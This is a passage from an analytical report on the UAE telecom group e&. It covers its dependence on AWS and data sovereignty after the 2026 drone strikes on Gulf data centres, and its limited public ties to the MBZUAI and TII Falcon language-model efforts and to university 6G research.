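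e& enterprise depends on foreign chips, but if Intel stopped deliveries, it could presumably keep running its existing machines and would get into trouble only when it needed repairs, updates or more capacity. Negotiations over chips have already affected UAE policy. In return for access to Nvidia processors and other American technology, the country agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

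Dependence on a foreign operator is more immediate. AWS runs its own data centres in the UAE, so it could in principle suspend a service there. As an American company, it is also subject to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities demand data a provider controls, even when the data is abroad. Encrypting data with keys that only the customer holds reduces this risk, but it is awkward for AI because the model needs readable input. If sovereignty means that only UAE law applies, storing data in the UAE isn't enough to achieve it, although Amazon calls its infrastructure "sovereign by design".

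An Emirati operator doesn't always make a cloud service sovereign either. Telecompaper's *Core42 launches partner programme* describes a separate Core42 public cloud, also labelled "sovereign", on which partners build with Microsoft's Azure services. A ministry would learn more by asking each seller who can read the data, who can switch the service off and which country's courts can give the seller orders.

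### The strikes on AWS

In March 2026, the location of the data became a physical risk. After US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, Iran had begun firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. AWS confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage.

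AWS divides its UAE region into three availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. If one zone fails, a customer with copies in another should be able to keep operating. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore resources and data that customers had kept only in one zone, mec1-az2. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes AWS as saying that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions, from backups or from data that remained accessible. AWS is replacing the damaged infrastructure and has promised an update "in the coming months".

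The outcome was worse in Bahrain, where AWS could not restore any data that customers had kept only in that region, because the damage reached several availability zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

In the UAE, a second copy in an undamaged zone would have been enough to save the data. In Bahrain, even several copies in the same AWS region might not have been enough, so a customer needed a copy with another provider or abroad. A strict rule that data may never leave the country can therefore make a ministry more likely to lose its data in a war.

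Some suppliers are trying to get around this. Oracle offers "digital embassies", according to *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Nagraj, 2026). The term usually means that one state keeps data in another under an agreement that the first state's law still applies. In their July announcement, e& UAE and Core42 also promised to work together to keep critical AI services running, and mentioned a disaster-recovery cloud that Core42 is developing for governments. It's unclear what part e& would have in that cloud.

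### Effects on e&

The one documented effect on a business in the e& group was a disruption to Careem. The news site EnterpriseAM listed Careem among the services that suffered outages or poor performance and then recovered as companies moved to AWS facilities in Europe, the United States and Asia. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reported Careem's statement that its services were fully operational by Tuesday 3 March. The disruption therefore seems to have lasted a few days at most.

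Even here, the effect on e& is hard to measure. Careem offers rides, food delivery and payments in one app, and e&'s stake was in Careem Technologies, the company behind the app. The reports don't distinguish between these services or state any financial loss.

No comparable evidence has emerged of damage to e&'s own networks, its OneCloud platform or Starzplay. e& also built a cloud platform with AWS, and some of its customers could have had data in the lost zone, but neither company has reported this. The agreement with AWS has about four years left, and neither company has announced a change to it because of the strikes.

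### New requirements for data centres

On the same day as the AWS announcement, Al Olama spoke with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. The minister said the UAE would change its requirements for data centres and stop promoting their locations, as Stan (2026) reported in *UAE minister*. He said data centres had become "more important than bridges" because people's whole lives were on their devices. Benioff told him that on the first day of the war Salesforce had lost both of its UAE backup sites, which ran through Amazon, and that it had since opened a backup data centre outside the country.

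Al Olama was describing a plan, and the government hasn't published the new requirements, so it is unclear whether they will apply to existing buildings, who will enforce them and when they will start. His AI and Data Authority would be an obvious candidate to write them, but other bodies could also set the construction and security rules.

G42 leads the UAE–US AI campus, which the partners had planned as a single site of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity. Four people told Reuters that it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to The Straits Times. Officials were also considering air defences, underground construction and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The first phase would continue with some extra protection. G42 said that work was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the details under review.

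If the government secures data centres by spreading them out, carriers will have more work. Buildings on a single campus can exchange data over the campus's own short cables, while scattered sites need long routes, with at least two to each site in case one fails. e& would be a natural supplier because its licence already requires it to remove single points of failure from its network, though it hasn't announced a contract for the campus. As a tenant, e& would also probably pay part of the cost of stronger buildings through its rent to Khazna.

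Secrecy about locations will make sovereignty claims harder to check. e& and Core42 named no building in July, and they now have a good security reason not to. Outsiders could still reasonably ask them for the number of sites, the distance between them and the results of recovery tests, since none of these would reveal the sites' locations to an attacker.

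## What e&amp; does with TII's Falcon models and with MBZUAI

Two public institutions in Abu Dhabi build language models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) works on the Jais and K2 models, and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes Falcon. e& signed a memorandum of understanding with MBZUAI in December 2023, but few results have become public. e& and TII have apparently never announced an agreement.

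### From Jais to the memorandum

e&'s link to the university's work started with a model. In August 2023 the G42 company Inception released Jais, an Arabic-English language model that it had developed with MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras. Cabral (2023), in *Abu Dhabi-developed AI large language model for Arabic unveiled*, lists e& as one of the launch partners, along with two federal ministries, the oil company ADNOC and the airline Etihad.

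It's less clear what the partners had agreed to do. TradeArabia reported that they "will start utilizing Jais". But Timothy Baldwin, who led the university's research team, told The Circuit that the next step was to sit down with the organisations and work out what to do (*Abu Dhabi is racing to make homegrown generative AI tools in Arabic*). He thought the first tools might handle customer service, contracts and workflows. So e& seems to have signed up before anyone had settled on a use. No e& product based on Jais appears to have followed. The developers announced a larger version, Jais 2, with 70 billion parameters, in December 2025 (MBZUAI, 2025).

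e& and MBZUAI signed the memorandum during COP28, about three months after Jais was released. Intelligent CIO reported it on 8 December 2023. The signatories were Sultan Al Hajji, MBZUAI's vice president for public affairs and alumni relations, and Harrison Lung, e&'s chief strategy officer. According to the announcement on Zawya, the purpose was "exploring collaboration" in staff training, joint projects and funding for start-ups. The announcement contains no budget, deadline or number of people to train, so it would be hard to judge whether either side had followed through.

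### What has come of it

e& was going to train its staff through the MBZUAI Executive Program, a course for senior managers that now lasts 16 weeks. The one visible trace since then has e& on the teaching side. Speakers from e& and the American software company Palantir talked about putting AI into practice to the cohort that finished in July 2025, according to MBZUAI (2025). The university described the 42 graduates by sector and named a few of them, none from e&.

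e& is also missing from the employers that the Abu Dhabi Media Office listed for the 37 graduates of the previous cohort, and from its list for a six-day version of the course. The second list is openly partial and the first may be too, so e& managers could have attended either one. More than 200 people had completed the main programme by mid-2025, and it would be a little surprising if none of them worked for e&.

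The memorandum also promised internships and jobs for MBZUAI students and graduates. It's unclear how many e& has hired. A company can recruit a few engineers without announcing it, so this part of the agreement may have worked better than the public record suggests.

e& and MBZUAI said they would do research together, develop uses for AI and bring products to market. These joint projects should be easier to see, because research papers list their authors' employers and products have to be advertised to customers. But no joint paper or product from the memorandum seems to have become public in the three years since. That suggests this part produced little, though the partners could have built something for e&'s internal use.

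e& and MBZUAI planned to "unlock" venture capital for start-ups, especially for sustainability, and the university would give e& access to the young companies it supports. e& capital would be the obvious investor, but the partners named no sum, and it's unclear whether e& has invested in any of these companies. Investment probably became less likely in 2026, when e& capital's holdings came under review.

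The results may have been thin because the memorandum didn't assign anyone a specific task. That seems likelier than a lack of contact at the top, since e&'s chairman, Al Zaabi, was also an MBZUAI trustee in early 2025.

e& doesn't need the memorandum to use the university's newest models. In September 2026, MBZUAI released K2 Horizon in six versions, one of which can run on a watch, as Combs (2026) reported in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*. The university's Institute of Foundation Models published the training data and code as well as the models, according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). e& could therefore check what a model had learned from before offering it to a ministry.

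### Falcon and its open weights

TII became widely known for language models in 2023, with Falcon 40B and then Falcon 180B. The number in each name is how many billions of parameters the model has, which are the values that training adjusts. TII trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Its recent releases are more specialised. Technology Innovation Institute's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) presented two models in January, Falcon-H1R 7B and Falcon-H1 Arabic. Computer Weekly described the Arabic model as first on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The newest releases date from 6 and 7 October. TII first published Alsuwaidi's *Falcon-Emirati* (2026), about a model for the Emirati dialect and culture. Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru's *Introducing Falcon ASR* (2026), on speech recognition, followed the next day.

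A telecom company could use Falcon ASR to turn a customer's phone call into text and Falcon-Emirati to draft the answer, if Falcon ASR transcribes the dialect well.

e& wouldn't need a contract with TII to try this, because TII releases Falcon with open weights. The weights are the parameters of the finished model, and anyone who has them can run it. e& could download the file, install it on its own processors and train it further on, say, old questions about phone bills. Customer data wouldn't have to leave e&, and TII might never find out. But e& would have to pay for the processors and engineers itself, and it would have no supplier to call if the model gave customers wrong answers.

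The licence limits how e& can use Falcon. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2023) described Falcon 180B as royalty-free for researchers and companies, under terms "based on" Apache 2.0. The standard Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep certain notices. Terms "based on" it may add other conditions, though, and newer Falcon models may have different terms. e& enterprise would need to check in particular whether it may sell other companies access to a Falcon model it hosts, since the terms for that can differ from those for internal use.

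### How Falcon reaches its users

ATRC, TII's parent, also set up a company called AI71 to sell products and support based on Falcon, starting with tools for law, medicine and education. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company* lists seven launch partners, including AWS, the consultancy PwC Middle East and Al Olama's AI Office, but not e&. The AI Office agreed to help with wider adoption.

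The Department of Government Enablement, another launch partner, provided the first documented deployment. In November 2023 it announced that TAMM, Abu Dhabi's government services platform, would be the first in the UAE to deploy Falcon. AI71 was to supply the models in a pilot project so that TAMM could answer residents' questions more naturally. The announcement came at the start of the pilot and included no results, so it doesn't show that TAMM still runs on Falcon.

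AWS offers Falcon to a much wider group. In May 2025, Amazon (2025) said that several Falcon models were already on SageMaker JumpStart, a catalogue of models that developers can deploy on Amazon's cloud. It said the latest ones would "soon" join Bedrock Marketplace, where customers can pay by usage. Middle East AI News' *TII's Falcon AI models to join Amazon Bedrock Marketplace* described the latest models as already available there. Either way, a company with an AWS account can now try Falcon without buying processors.

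TII also runs a public chat service. Open Innovation AI, which supplies the system behind it, wrote in *Democratizing Access to Falcon* (2026) that the service had grown to more than 1,000 active users. That is small for a model family with Falcon's reputation, but the count excludes people who download the weights or use them through AWS.

In September 2026 TII signed an agreement with Core42, e&'s computing partner. The agreement's stated aims concern security. According to Technical Review Middle East's *Core42 and TII partner to boost UAE digital sovereignty*, the two will develop home-grown digital tools and defences for critical infrastructure, and keep sensitive data and communications in the country. TII brings its research in cryptography and cybersecurity. It has ten research centres, in fields from quantum technology to propulsion, so the agreement won't necessarily involve Falcon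 or bring it into e&'s services.

### Whether e& uses Falcon

There is no public evidence that e& uses Falcon. e& doesn't mention the model in its announcements of the main AI platforms it sells, and no agreement with TII has been found in English or Arabic sources. e& could still be using Falcon without having announced it, because anyone can download the weights.

It seems unlikely that e& has built a large public service on Falcon, since neither e& nor TII has announced one. Both would have had good reasons to advertise it, because a national telecom company running a national model is an attractive story. e& readily makes such announcements. For example, TRENDS MENA's *MBRSC, e& enterprise ink MoU* reports that e& enterprise signed a memorandum to commercialise the AI models of the Mohammed Bin Rashid Space Centre, a public body in Dubai. The centre stood to gain from e& enterprise's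 resources, however, whereas TII already has AI71 to sell its work. The lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence against a small internal tool, which e& would have little reason to publicise.

e& and TII do have several suppliers in common. The closest overlap is probably through the American chip company Nvidia. In 2025 TII announced that Falcon-H1 would be available as an Nvidia NIM, a package that makes a model easier to install and run (Aletihad, 2025). e& UAE uses NIM in its internal "AI factory", a system on its own premises for building AI agents, according to DataRobot's *e& UAE scales AI from the ground up*. But Nvidia packages many models this way, and DataRobot, which supplies the agent software, doesn't say which ones e& UAE has installed.

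Open Innovation AI is another supplier that e& and TII share. Its *Establishing a Sovereign AI Lab for National-Scale Innovation in the UAE* (2026) describes an AI Lab it built with e& UAE, where companies and government bodies can test AI on a closed system. The lab uses the same management software as TII's Falcon chat, but that software isn't tied to any one model. e&'s rival du also works with Open Innovation AI, as Security MEA reported in *du and Open Innovation AI Advance UAE Sovereign Agentic AI Strategy*.

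AWS and Core42 also work with both e& and TII. Suppliers of this size serve many large organisations in the UAE, so these overlaps would be likely whether or not e& used Falcon. However, they mean e& could adopt Falcon quickly.

### The models e& does name

e& usually names the platform and leaves out the model. The announcement of e& enterprise's platform with Intel and Dell, carried by Zawya (2025), names no language model, and neither does the one that e& published for the UAE Sovereign AI Platform. The Sovereign AI Platform would be a natural place for Falcon, given the partners' emphasis on local engineering, but they list no language model among its Emirati-made parts.

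Core42's Compass service gives customers access to more than 50 models, including OpenAI's GPT and open-source models, according to Middle East AI News' *e& UAE, Core42 launch sovereign AI compute platform*. Falcon could be among them, but the article doesn't mention it.

e& has named IBM's generative AI platform, watsonx.ai, for its own operations. In IBM's *Etisalat by e&*, e&'s technology chief said the company looked forward to using it for more personal customer service, which is a plan rather than a deployment. The AI factory has more definite uses, such as predicting credit risk, choosing offers for customers and planning the network. Much of this is ordinary prediction from tables of data, which may not require a language model.

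### Research with other universities

e&'s academic work has been more concrete in telecommunications. The longest-running example is the Etisalat BT Innovation Centre (EBTIC) at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, which the university founded with Etisalat and the British telecom company BT. It develops intelligent systems for networks, including predictive analytics and tools for designing mobile coverage.

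In December 2019 the three founders agreed to give the centre AED 110 million (about US$30 million) over five years, and the ICT Fund, a public body, provided another AED 70 million. By then the centre had applied for patents on more than 30 inventions, been granted ten, and published over 200 scientific papers, according to Khalifa University's *Hamed Bin Zayed witnesses EBTIC Founders signing agreement* (2019). The TDRA signed its own funding agreement for the centre in 2021 (Khalifa University, 2021). The founders' funding would have ended around the end of 2024, and it's unclear whether they renewed it.

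e&'s memorandum with New York University Abu Dhabi led to results within months. They signed it in January 2025 to research 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, according to The Brand Berries' *e& Joins Forces With NYU Abu Dhabi To Advance 6G Research* (2025). By October they had published a joint white paper and sent data over a terahertz radio link at 145 gigabits per second, fast enough to transfer 10 terabytes in about nine minutes, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *UAE Makes History*. The university didn't give the length of the link, which matters because terahertz signals fade quickly in air.

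Also in October 2025, e& UAE signed a memorandum with Khalifa University and Zayed University for a 6G innovation hub and shared testbeds, where researchers and start-ups can try out technology before a commercial launch. The memorandum covers research, student training, the universities' role in the hub, and courses for professionals (e&, 2025). The testbeds use a system from IEEE, an engineering association, according to its *The Future of Connectivity Starts Now*. The white paper that e& UAE and Khalifa University published in March 2026 is a modest result in the same field.

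These projects probably got further than the one with MBZUAI because the researchers needed e&'s national network and the engineers who run it. A university that trains its own language models can do most of its work without a telecom company.

e&'s clearest AI commitment to a university is part of a supply deal. It agreed to sponsor an AI laboratory at Zayed University's Dubai campus, in a package that also included Wi-Fi for the Abu Dhabi campus and a five-year programme to supply devices, according to a press release on TradingView (2025).
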